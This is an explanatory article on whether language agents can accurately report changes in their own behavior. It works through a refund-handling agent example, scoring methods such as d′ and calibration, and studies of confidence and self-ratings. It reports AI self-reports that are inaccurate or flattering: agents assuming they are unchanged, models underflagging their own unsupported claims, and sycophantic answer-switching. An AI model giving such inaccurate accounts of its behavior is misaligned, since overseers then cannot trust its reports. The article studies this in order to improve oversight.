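# Can language agents accurately monitor their own behavioral consistency?

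## What self-monitoring of behavior involves

A language agent is software that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue the text it is given. The surrounding software gives the model instructions and messages, turns some of its output into actions, such as querying a database or issuing a refund, and returns the results as more text. People who run an agent want to know whether it still behaves as it did when they last checked, and the easiest way to find out is to ask it. Its reply is a self-report, which is any statement a model makes about its own behavior, preferences or traits, or about changes in them.

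For example, an agent that answers an online shop's customers might have handled some refund disputes in one session last month and more in another session two weeks ago. A session is one conversation or task run with its own context. At the start of a third session today, a supervisor asks, "Do you still handle refund disputes as you did last month?" The agent has the shop's standing instructions, a list of tools (look up an order, issue a refund, escalate to a human), the supervisor's question, and any notes the software has loaded from earlier sessions. If there are no notes, the agent can read nothing about what it did last month. It can still answer, "Yes, I check the order first and then apply the policy," and that answer may be true.

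Psychologists call the ability to observe and direct one's own thinking metacognition. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, divide it into monitoring, such as judging how well a task is going, and control, such as switching strategy in response. The supervisor's question requires only monitoring, but it is difficult because the agent must compare two points in time and has direct access to only one of them. Researchers have not settled whether language models have metacognition of any sort. Liu and colleagues cite some studies that found reflective behavior resembling it and others that found models far from giving useful judgments of their own confidence.

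Behavioral consistency means giving the same distribution of responses to the same situations at two points in time, allowing for random sampling. The definition compares distributions rather than single responses because an unchanged model will still treat the same customer differently on different days.

### Why identical runs diverge

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

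*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. Software called the decoder draws a token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. Then the model scores the possible next tokens.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate this with a toy example of a refund dispute, in which the model chooses among four next steps. At a temperature of 1, it assigns a probability of 0.637 to looking up the order, 0.202 to escalating, 0.142 to asking the customer for clarification and 0.019 to denying the request. With these probabilities, two runs from the same starting point will take different steps about 53% of the time (one minus the sum of the squared probabilities). At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869, but the two runs still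 differ about 24% of the time. In a chat, the difference might only change the phrasing. In an agent, as Hydari and Iqbal stress, a different step returns a different result from the database, which becomes input to the next step, so one different token can change the decision about the refund.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI lab Thinking Machines, points out that commercial services return varying answers even at temperature zero, when the decoder always takes the most probable token. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the composition of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of rounded numbers. A different order gives a slightly different sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens are nearly tied, a discrepancy in the last digit can change which one ranks first.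 The refund agent's decision may therefore depend on who else was using the server.

Agents' results vary widely when they repeat the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, at temperature zero wherever the model offered that setting. One of their two test suites simulates customer service, including refunds. They scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, four successes in five get 0.36 and three in five get 0.04. Average scores were low to modest for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but vary the order. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that results varied on between 18.0% and 46.0%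 of 50 repeated tasks, depending on the model. Of 24 tasks passed at least once, only 12 were passed every time. The amount of variation also differed between two rounds of testing with one model in the same configuration, which gave 25.3% and 46.0% on overlapping sets of tasks, a wider gap than the choice of tasks would be expected to produce.

These studies measure repeatability within one period, whereas behavioral consistency is measured between two. An agent that looks up the order in 64% of disputes both last month and this month is consistent in the sense that matters to the supervisor, although any two of its runs may well differ. Another agent could act identically on every run within each month, yet have switched from refunding to refusing between them. Single episodes are little help in telling these cases apart. A conventional statistical test would need roughly 200 disputes from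 each month to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the look-up rate from 64% to 50%, so an agent that recalled one dispute from last month, even in full detail, could not tell whether its rate had fallen.

### Five sources of difference

A model does not retain past sessions by itself. Answering customers does not change its weights, the learned numbers that determine its scores. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's working state as the user's goal, the conversation so far, any memory or retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The software writes some of this out as text, and the model receives only that text. When a session closes, its conversation is lost unless the software has stored some of it and loads it again. The model can therefore draw on last month's disputes in today's session only if the text includes them or someone has used them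 for further training.

Now suppose the supervisor has two transcripts of nearly the same complaint, and one ends in a refund while the other ends in an escalation. The difference may be entirely sampling noise, in which case the agent would be correct to reply, "yes, I still handle them the same way." Or the customers may have worded the complaint differently, so the same agent received different input. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task's instructions in five ways that kept the meaning, and found that some models lost considerably more accuracy than others. Surprisingly, most of the models were more robust to failing tools than to paraphrased instructions. Whether a different response to a reworded complaint counts as inconsistency depends on whether the supervisor regards the two complaints as the same situation, which most supervisors would.

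The second transcript may also come from the fortieth dispute in one long conversation. Everything the model writes and every tool result it receives becomes part of the text that shapes its next response, so the thirty-nine earlier disputes would have influenced that one. Drift is a change in an agent's behavior that nobody asked for, whether over a conversation, across sessions or between versions. Drift that comes only from the conversation disappears when the session ends, and an agent asked about it in a new session starts again from its original instructions.

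The two remaining sources of change last beyond the session. First, someone may have edited the agent's stored notes or standing instructions, for instance by lowering the sum above which a human must approve a refund. Customers then deal with a changed agent even though the model is the same. Because this change is deliberate, it is not drift. Second, the model's weights may differ. The shop may have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of the shop's own, or the provider may have updated the model behind the service. Hydari and Iqbal list such updates among the things that setting the temperature to zero does not prevent.

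The list is not quite exhaustive. An operator can also change the distribution of responses by raising the temperature, without changing any text or weights, and no agent could learn this from its instructions.

### Four routes to a correct answer

Agents of this kind read and write text, but they get no readout of their weights or of their activations. Activations are the numbers that arise inside the model while it processes a particular text. Because weights and activations produce the reply, information in them could influence it without being displayed. That leaves four ways for a self-report to be correct.

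A model can use general knowledge to describe how an AI customer service assistant would probably handle a refund, because it has read a great deal about customer service and AI assistants. It can also guess that not much has changed. If nine agents in ten behave the same from one month to the next, an agent that always replies "unchanged" will be right nine times in ten but will miss every change.

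An agent does better with a record that covers both periods. It can compare logs of last month's disputes with this month's and find a change from any of the five sources, though it may not be able to tell which source was responsible. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the text the model received, its output, the action taken, the tool's result, any retries and any intervention by a guardrail (an automatic check on the agent's actions), because the final answer alone often doesn't show where the variation arose. For example, two months of approved refunds look identical in a list of outcomes even if the agent stopped verifying customers' identity halfway through. A summary the agent wrote at the end of an earlier session is even weaker evidence because it is itself a self-report.

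Dispositions in the weights are a less obvious source of information about an agent's behavior. The same weights produce both the way the agent handles disputes and the way it describes handling them. Training that makes a model quick to grant refunds may also make it more likely to describe itself as lenient, even with no examples of its leniency in context. Such a description would apply to the current model. If the weights have been replaced since last month, the new model can't compare its habits with the old model's unless a text describes them.

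Last, a model might have some ability to describe its current activations. For example, it might report that refunding and escalating were nearly tied just now, or that a passage in its own turn reads like someone else's writing. This could help it monitor its behavior within the session, but not its behavior last month, because those activations no longer exist.

| Source of difference | General knowledge | A record | Dispositions in the weights | Current activations |
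|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | That runs vary, in general | The spread, given many logged runs | Perhaps rough odds for each action | Perhaps how close the present choice is |
| Changed prompt wording | That wording can matter | Yes, if the log keeps both wordings | No | No |
| Drift within a long conversation | That it can happen | Yes, while the early turns remain readable | No, since the weights have not moved | Perhaps the present state, without the earlier one |
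| Edited memory or instructions | No | Only with an older copy, or logs of conduct | No | No |
| Changed weights | That providers update models | Yes, from conduct before and after, or a version note | Perhaps the new habit, without the old one | Perhaps effects on present processing, without a baseline |

The routes differ in how much the agent contributes that an outsider could not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introspection must produce judgments relatively directly, not by inference from information about the outside world. Judgments based on general knowledge or records do not meet this condition, while judgments an agent made by reading its own activations would. Dispositions are a borderline case because they shape the answer directly but need not involve any observation of the behavior. Privileged access is a narrower and more practical notion. A model has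 it when it can use information about itself that an outside observer given the same text cannot. A correct answer alone does not show which route produced it, so tests need an outside observer for comparison.

### The human precedent

Psychologists found the same difficulty in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which something demonstrably influenced people's behavior but they could not say what it was. In a 1931 experiment by Maier, subjects had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart to hold both at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Those who had also seen a useless hint credited that one and denied that the real one had played any part.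 Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for the causes of their behavior may take the general-knowledge route, consulting a theory of what would plausibly cause it, and that when they are right, it is because the theory happens to fit. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, a later contribution to the dispute over introspection, contrasts this view with that of Ericsson and Simon, who in 1984 defended verbal reports as a rich source of data when combined with other kinds.

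Nisbett and Wilson's evidence on change is more relevant to the supervisor's question. They describe a 1973 study in which Goethals and Reckman recorded high school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, the experimenters put the students in discussion groups with a well-prepared confederate who argued the other side. Most of the students who had favored busing came out against it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, and warned them that they would check their answers against the originals. Students who had not taken part in such a discussion recalled their opinions accurately. On average, the students who had changed sides remembered having opposed busing all along, and no student reported that the discussion had changed his position. Bem and McConnell got much the same result in 1970 by having people write essays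 against their own views.

*A Critical Appraisal of Self-Perception Theory* (Sivacek, 1978) summarizes Daryl Bem's theory, from his papers of 1965 and 1972, that people have no direct knowledge of their inner states and infer them from their behavior and its circumstances. An agent reading its own log is in the same position, and an agent without a log doesn't even have a record of its behavior to infer from. Michael Ross (1989) proposed that people reconstruct their earlier attitudes by starting from the present one and applying an implicit theory of how stable attitudes are and what tends to change them. If the theory assumes stability but the attitude has changed, people remember their earlier attitude as closer to their present one than it was. Ross allowed that people apply these theories only under certain conditions, and *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection* examines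 what those conditions might be, using Romanians' memories of their political and economic past. The refund agent without notes can reconstruct its past behavior in a similar way, by starting from how its instructions tell it to treat a dispute today, assuming that software stays the same, and answering yes. The students in the control group could check such an assumption against their own memories, but the agent has only what someone chose to load.

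## How self-monitoring is scored

A useful score must give no credit to an agent that simply assumes it never changes. Suppose the supervisor pairs 200 refund sessions from last month with 200 from this month, and knows that 40 of the pairs contain a real change in behavior. For each pair, the agent reads whatever notes it has and says whether its behavior changed.

| | Agent says "changed" | Agent says "unchanged" | Total |
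|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior changed | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Behavior did not change | 8 | 152 | 160 |

The agent is right about 164 of the 200 pairs, or 82%. An agent that always says "unchanged" is right about 160, or 80%, even though it detects no changes. Accuracy barely separates the two agents because most of the pairs are unchanged.

It helps to score the two rows separately. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of real changes that the agent reports, 12/40 = 0.30. The false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of unchanged pairs in which it reports a change, 8/160 = 0.05. Balanced accuracy is the average of *H* and 1 − *F*, the share of unchanged pairs that the agent correctly reports as unchanged, (0.30 + 0.95)/2 = 0.625. The agent that always says "unchanged" gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, which is the expected score for random guessing.

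### Sensitivity and willingness to report

Balanced accuracy still mixes how well an agent can detect changes with how willing it is to report them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that each pair gives the agent some amount of evidence for a change. The amount varies along one normal curve for changed pairs and along another, equally wide, for unchanged pairs. The agent reports a change whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations:

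*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the refund agent, *z*(0.30) = −0.52 and *z*(0.05) = −1.64, so *d*′ is about 1.12. A *d*′ of zero would mean the agent reports changes equally often whether or not they happened. A separate measure, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], describes the agent's threshold for reporting a change and is 1.08 here. A positive value means the agent is biased toward reporting no change.

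If the same agent, with the same evidence, lowered its threshold to the midpoint between the curves, it would catch about 71% of the changes and raise false alarms on about 29% of the unchanged pairs. Its accuracy would fall from 82% to 71%, well below that of the agent that never reports a change. Its balanced accuracy would rise from 0.625 to 0.71, and its *d*′ would stay the same.

A prompt can move the threshold. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 sort sentences into two classes, such as spoken or written language. In some runs, the prompt included a warning that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5's threshold on the spoken-or-written task moved from −1.21 to 1.00 depending on which answer the warning was about. The other models' thresholds mostly shifted in the expected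 direction too, but by less. A supervisor who stresses the risk of missing changes should therefore expect an agent to report more changes, both true and false, without having become better at detecting them.

If the agent gives a probability of change instead of a yes or no, the supervisor can plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen changed pair gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yes-or-no reports supply only one point on the curve, so the area depends on how the evaluator fills in the rest. For the refund agent, straight lines from that point to the corners give an area of 0.625, the same as its balanced accuracy, while the normal distributions behind *d*′ give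 about 0.79.

Small samples make these scores imprecise. With only 40 real changes, a 95% confidence interval for the agent's *d*′ runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.6. Another problem is that *z* is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. A common remedy adds half a case to every cell of the table. This gives the agent that never reports a change a *d*′ of about 0.49, even though it shows no ability to detect changes, because there are four times as many unchanged pairs as changed ones. The two raw rates are a better guide for an agent like that.

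### A baseline of repeated runs

To fill in the table, the supervisor must first know which pairs contain a real change, and comparing one old transcript with one new one is not enough to tell. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) measured how far off such a comparison can be. The test system answered questions using documents from a search index. Ning and Li enlarged the index sevenfold, kept the model and prompt fixed, and asked each of 400 questions twice with each index. A judge model then decided whether two answers gave the same fact, without seeing which index was used for each.

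Answers based on different indexes disagreed 21.1% of the time. But answers based on the same index already disagreed 10.9% of the time, so only the remaining 10.25 percentage points count as change. With literal text matching in place of the judge, the figures were 81.2% and 74.8%, and nearly all of the apparent change was noise. Ning and Li's measure is the difference:

*D* = (disagreement between periods) − (average disagreement within periods)

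Behavioral change can be measured as the disagreement rate between runs from different periods, minus the average disagreement rate between runs within each period. For exact matching on a single question, the expected value of this difference is ½ Σ (*p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*))², where *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* in the earlier and later periods. It is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same, which is what behavioral consistency requires. Estimating it takes at least two runs from each period, because measuring disagreement within a period requires comparing two runs.

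Two runs are the minimum for a comparison, but they are too few to reliably show a subtle change. If the refund agent's look-up rate again fell from 64% to 50%, and it escalated every case it didn't look up, two runs from different months would take different steps 50% of the time, compared with an average of 48% for two runs from the same month. The change would be hard to see by comparing transcripts, even though it is large enough to matter to customers.

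Evaluators need a separate baseline for each model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports how consistently models answered survey questions when they played the same respondent ten times. On one measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97, while GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.60. The same raw difference between two sessions could therefore be strong evidence of change in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash but ordinary variation in GPT-5.4-mini.

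### Confidence and calibration

Most research on self-monitoring in language models tests whether a model can tell which of its answers are correct, rather than whether it can tell if its behavior has changed. Psychologists call a judgment about the task a type 1 judgment, and a judgment about whether that first judgment was right a type 2 judgment. When an agent judges whether its behavior changed, that is a type 1 judgment, even though it is about the agent itself, and the agent's confidence in that answer is a type 2 judgment. In studies of factual confidence, the type 1 judgment is about the world, such as who wrote a certain book, and the self-report is the model's confidence in its answer.

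The type 2 AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated thing turns out true. To measure it, evaluators usually sort the *N* reports into bins by stated confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

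where *n*_b is the number of reports in bin *b*. A low error can be worthless. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time. Its calibration error is zero, and its confidence tells the user nothing about which answers to trust. A second model says 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and is right 80% of the time. Its error works out at 0.16, yet its confidence picks out every mistake. The refund agent could achieve perfect calibration on the 200 pairs by giving each a 20% chance of containing a change.

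Type 2 AUROC has a different weakness. It falls when the task gets harder, even if the person uses the available evidence equally well, because someone who can barely do a task has little evidence to base confidence on. Meta-*d*′ corrects for this. It is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. To estimate it, researchers count how often each confidence level accompanies right and wrong answers, then find the value that makes the observed ratings most likely, keeping the decision threshold in the same position relative to sensitivity.

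Metacognitive efficiency is meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′. Suppose the refund agent also rated its confidence in each "changed" or "unchanged" answer, and the ratings gave a meta-*d*′ of 0.84. Its efficiency would be 0.84/1.12 = 0.75, meaning that its confidence ratings used about three quarters of the sensitivity shown in its answers. Liu and colleagues note that a ratio above 1 indicates that confidence draws on information that did not go into the answer. The ratio cannot replace *d*′, because an agent that detects change poorly can still have a high ratio if its confidence is lower when it is guessing.

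### "Would I answer the same way again?"

A supervisor can also ask the agent to predict its next run and check the prediction against reruns, which requires no hand labeling. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, ran a model ten times on each prompt. The target for each run is the share of the other valid runs that ended in the same final answer, regardless of wording. If seven of ten runs on a dispute end in a refund and three in an escalation, the correct forecast is 6/9 (0.67) after a refund and 2/9 (0.22) after an escalation.

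The forecasts were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 when they put the runs in the right order and 0 when there is no relation. Rank correlation ignores the overall level, so overstating consistency by 20 points everywhere doesn't lower an agent's score. A calibration check would detect this. The targets are also rough estimates. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) uses the same kind of estimate for yes-or-no prompts, the share of *n* calls that came back positive. With ten calls and a true rate of 0.7, the standard error of that share is about 0.14. In Levy and colleagues' tests, a model made less accurate forecasts from its own transcript than larger models did from the same transcript.

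Other tests vary what the model has to predict. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, ask the model to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change its final answer. *SelfReflect* (2025) describes a way to score a written summary of all the answers a model might give, with the most likely ones marked, by comparing it with answers sampled from that model. The "Second Chance Game" in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) doesn't use a self-report. It measures how often a model chooses a different answer from the one it gave in a baseline test, which requires it to anticipate that answer. When models did choose a different answer, most of them usually picked their second choice from the baseline test, which suggests some anticipation, though random noise could explain part of the pattern.

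All of these tests cover one version of a model at one time. An agent might correctly predict that it will refund a borderline customer in two out of three runs but fail to detect that last month it would have done so in one out of three.

### The outside-observer comparison

An agent may score high only because it found the change in its logs. The outside-observer comparison tests for this by giving another model or a person the same text and question, scoring both the same way and comparing the results. Suppose an outsider reads the refund agent's notes and catches 14 of the 40 changes, with 8 false alarms. The outsider's *d*′ is 1.26, higher than the agent's 1.12. The agent's reports might still be useful, but they show no sign of privileged access.

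If the outsider caught only 6 changes, its *d*′ would be 0.61, and the gap of 0.51 would look like privileged access. But with 40 real changes, a gap that size could easily be due to chance, and even a reliable gap might only mean that the outsider was a weaker reader.

Researchers have tested models' self-knowledge by comparing them with other models. *Looking Inward* (2024) compares a model's predictions of its own behavior with those of a second model trained on the same data about that behavior, so both have had the same chance to learn the pattern. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) sets a stricter standard, because two models can differ in many respects besides self-knowledge. It counts a model's reports as introspection only if they predict that model better than they predict another with nearly identical internal knowledge.

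*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) adds two comparisons. One uses a committee of other models as the outsider, and the other asks the same model once about itself and once about AI systems in general. If the model's answer about itself draws on self-knowledge, the two answers should differ more for behaviors in which the model actually departs from the average of its peers. Experiments of these kinds have produced conflicting results on whether models have any advantage in predicting their own behavior.

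When an agent reports how its behavior has changed, the outsider it is compared with needs access to the same notes, logs and version labels. Otherwise, an agent that has seen last month's transcripts will beat an outsider that has not, and the gap will reflect access to the transcripts rather than skill at self-monitoring.

### What confidence studies have found

Servajean and Servajean ran the most direct test of metacognitive efficiency in large commercial models. Three models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The first task used 20,000 sentences and the other two used 10,000 each, so sampling error is small.

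| Task | Model | *d*′ | Type 2 AUROC | Meta-*d*′/*d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Spoken or written | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
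| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence carried information about their answers, but never all that was available. The table also shows why the choice of measure matters. DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 when judging whether sentences were positive or negative to 0.57 when spotting missing words, but its efficiency barely changed. AUROC fell only because the model was much worse at spotting missing words, not because its self-knowledge collapsed.

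Cacioli tested factual questions, which is closer to how people use chatbots, but with four small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 trivia and search questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. Confidence was measured as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, so the study shows what information the output probabilities contain but does not show whether the model could report it. At a temperature of 1, the AUROC on the trivia questions was between 0.76 and 0.85. Letting each model skip the half of the questions on which it was least confident raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2.

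An earlier version of Cacioli's paper used meta-*d*′, but the current version does not. The method requires a choice between two alternatives, which open questions don't offer. If researchers substitute "correct" and "incorrect" for the two alternatives, they compute *d*′ and meta-*d*′ from the same table, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli instead reports the mutual information between confidence and correctness, divided by the total uncertainty about correctness. This score ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 on the trivia questions.

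The current version also withdraws the finding that more accurate models had less informative confidence. The automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it did not recognize a right answer inside a longer sentence. After the correction, the perfect inverse ranking between accuracy and informativeness weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. Scoring reports of change carries the same risk, since mistakes about which sessions really changed will look like mistakes by the agent.

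Stated confidence also depends on the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for their confidence in answers to knowledge, mathematics and misconception questions. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini gave 100 in 68% of cases, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

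A scale of 0 to 20 raised the efficiency ratio for every model, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. A scale of 60 to 100 lowered it for every model, because their ratings kept clustering near the top. Dai and Wang derive *d*′ from confidence and correctness, a practice Cacioli objects to. Their ratios are therefore doubtful as measures of efficiency, but the clustering does not depend on them. A supervisor who asks for the probability, in percent, of a change may well get only a few round numbers, although Dai and Wang did not test that question.

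### Within one model and between models

The evidence is less encouraging for an overseer who may want to use self-reports to choose between agents. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) studied claims that models make about their users. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and had the models write texts such as a dating profile, a recommendation letter and a description of the person's apartment. Each model then audited its own text by listing every claim about the user and marking those that rested on a stereotype or had no basis. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged the same texts. Its verdicts on whether a claim was unsupported matched a human annotator's in 95% of a sample of 400. It found that 35% to 49% of claims were unsupported, depending on the model that wrote them.

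Within a single model, the audits were fairly informative. Sun and colleagues tested whether the share of claims a model flagged in a response predicted whether the judge would rate that response worse than the model's median. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 and exceeded 0.75 for nine of the 12 models. Each AUROC is based on ranking 900 whole responses, so it does not show how well a model would sort individual claims. It also does not show privileged access, because the judge was itself a model reading the same text.

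Models that flagged a smaller share of their own claims as unsupported tended to have a larger share judged unsupported. Qwen3-8B flagged the smallest share, 13%, and had the largest share judged unsupported, 49%. Kimi-K2.5 flagged 58%, while the judge found 43% unsupported. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between self-reported and judged rates was −0.60 (*p* = 0.044). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and several of the models come from the same families, so a true correlation of zero is still possible. Even if the correlation were zero, choosing the model with the lowest self-reported rate would be no better than choosing at random.

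Sun and colleagues suspect that some models are stricter than others in what they label as unsupported. In signal detection terms, the models have different thresholds, so the rate at which a model reports problems depends on its threshold as much as on how many problems there are. Similarly, if one refund agent reports three changes in its behavior a month and another reports ten, the second may have changed more, or it may just have a lower threshold for reporting a change. Testing both agents on known changes and known non-changes would distinguish these explanations.

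### Why the skill may not carry over

Even if a model can tell which of its answers are right, there are good reasons to doubt that it can tell whether it has changed. When it answers a question, its current processing contains some evidence about correctness, such as how strongly it prefers one answer to the others. Detecting a change requires comparing the present with an earlier state, which the current processing may not contain. Suppose a refund agent always escalated damaged-goods complaints, and an update makes it always refund them instead. The agent may be 95% confident in a refund, and the refund may be correct under the shop's policy, but its confidence would be the same if it had been issuing such refunds for a year.

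Correctness and stability also differ in practice. In Ning and Li's experiment, enlarging the index changed accuracy by only 1.5 points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but on 40 of the 400 questions the system switched from one repeated answer to a different repeated answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that seven leading models differed greatly in how often they abandoned a correct answer when given a counterargument, and that their accuracy did not predict which would do so. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time. That answer would be perfectly consistent, but a good judge of correctness would give it low confidence.

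Stated confidence and agreement between runs are separate signals, even when both are used to predict correctness. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on mathematics questions, agreement between two samples predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.705. A single statement of confidence did about as well, at 0.713. Combining the statements from eight samples raised that to 0.814, and agreement remained less predictive than stated confidence with up to eight samples.

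Metacognitive skill doesn't transfer smoothly even between much more similar tasks. Mistral's efficiency fell from 0.90 to 0.69 between two ways of classifying a sentence. For all four of Cacioli's models, confidence was least informative in science and technology. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT models largely failed to predict what they would later remember, and others in which models struggled to adjust their confidence based on past performance. Both tasks resemble the supervisor's question more than trivia does, because the model must relate its present state to its past or future performance. Some of those models are old, and newer ones may do better.

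Confidence could still help a little. An agent that can tell when refunding and escalating are nearly tied can flag the disputes where its decisions are likely to vary, so the supervisor knows which ones to rerun. A small change in the weights would probably alter those decisions first.

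## Questionnaires compared with conduct

A supervisor can ask an agent to describe itself today and again next month, then compare the answers, but this only works if the descriptions track the agent's behavior. Many researchers have tested this at a single point in time. A model rates its traits, intentions or preferences, often by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious." It then does tasks that a cautious model would handle differently from a bold one, and the researchers check whether its ratings predict what it does.

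Some of these studies compare different models to see whether those with higher self-ratings for caution act more cautiously. Others vary a single model's settings and check whether it acts more cautiously under the settings where it rates itself higher. Varying one model's settings comes closer to the supervisor's task of following one agent over time.

### Personality ratings and assigned personas

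Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 chat models two questionnaires written for people. One covers the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the other covers self-regulation. In separate sessions, the models did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

- In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards win points and bad ones lose them.
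- In an association test, it paired names typical of different social groups with favorable or unfavorable words, which measures implicit bias.
- In a conformity test, it judged a moral dilemma, then judged it again after reading that the user disagreed. Switching sides counts as sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user.
- In an honesty test, it answered factual questions, stated its confidence, and stated it again on review.

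Research on people predicts how traits should relate to behavior on these tasks. For example, people with more self-regulation take fewer risks. In the models, about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the direction found in people. Chance alone would make about 5% of the links significant at the usual threshold, so the ratings probably had some relation to behavior. But interpreting them like a person's ratings would have given the wrong direction for about half of the significant links. Only Qwen3-235B matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

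Han and colleagues then told the models to adopt a persona, a character with its own tone and values, and tested how well a model's scores predicted whether it had received those instructions. With one wording of an "agreeable" persona, a rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 50. The same rise in sycophancy, which agreeable people tend to show, multiplied the odds by 1.03, and by at most about 1.4 with other wordings. Similarly, a self-regulation persona raised the models' ratings of their self-regulation, but their risk-taking in the card game did not predict whether they had received it.

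If the shop rewrote its refund agent's persona, the agent's self-ratings might therefore indicate a large change in behavior when there had been almost none. However, Han and colleagues tested personas only on sycophancy and risk-taking, which they chose because these behaviors had already shown the most counterintuitive patterns. Other behaviors may follow a persona more closely.

### Asking about the task itself

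Even in people, broad traits predict specific actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The weak results for models could therefore be due to the questionnaire. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with 11 models and four tasks: the card game, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias.

The questionnaires follow the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people form an intention based on their attitude to an action, what they think others expect of them and how much control they feel they have. The intention then leads to the action. Each question is about a specific action in specific circumstances, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

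The researchers ran each model under 54 settings, which combined different temperatures, random seeds, system prompts (standing instructions) and two versions of the questionnaire. The two versions described contrasting policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. For each model and task, the researchers calculated the correlation between ratings and behavior across the settings. They never told the models to act consistently with their questionnaire answers.

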